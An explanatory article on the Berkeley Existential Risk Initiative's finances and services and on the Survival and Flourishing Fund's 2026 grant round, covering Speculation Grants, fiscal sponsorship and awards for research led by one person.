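BERI has returned to something close to its original plan, offering free services to university research groups working on existential risk. Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for BERI's university collaboration program so that BERI could accept more groups for 2024.

The charity has grown without its old grants program. Its expenses were $3.8 million in 2018 and, according to Grantable, rose from about $2.4 million in 2021 to nearly $7 million in 2023. In 2023 it made two grants totaling $66,000, less than 1 percent of its expenses, though that count may leave out grants to individuals. It still occasionally makes a large grant, such as the one to MATS Research in its 2024 tax return. On its 2026 home page, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative says it has supported more than 105 research groups and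 projects, including university laboratories, fellowship programs and policy initiatives.

BERI now also applies for grants from the fund it helped to start. In the 2026 main round, SFF recommended $549,000 for BERI's general support, from Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. BERI is also the receiving charity for several other projects in the round. The largest, the Oxford China Policy Lab, is due to receive $1,395,000, not counting $206,000 that is probably a pledge to match other donations. Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support, is BERI's volunteer president.

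### One-person projects in SFF's 2026 round

SFF expects the 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its earlier estimate and about 32 times the total of the recommendations it listed in 2019. Twelve Recommenders were to assess applications in a general track, a track on using AI to strengthen freedom, and a track on using AI to help people with little power.

To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first receive a Speculation Grant, a faster award that SFF offers all year. Volunteers with their own budgets approve these grants, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. More than 95 percent of the applications assessed in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. A Recommender can admit an application without one, but this is rare. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has one.

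The Survival and Flourishing Fund still cannot recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor, and its 2026 guidance no longer suggests SAF as an alternative. Incorporated companies with a bank account can apply in their own name, so a lone software engineer could qualify by setting one up.

Research led by one person still gets money when a charity agrees to receive it. SFF recommended $207,000 to the Good Forever Foundation for work led by James Payor on the foundations of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended. It also recommended $26,000 for research led by Petr Salaba, to be received by Epistea, a charity that also receives money for several other applicants.

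Payor's award is larger than any BERI made in 2018, and Salaba's is smaller than that round's average. Neither is strictly a grant to an individual, because the money goes to the charity, which may have to cover other costs from it. SFF does not list what either researcher will be paid.
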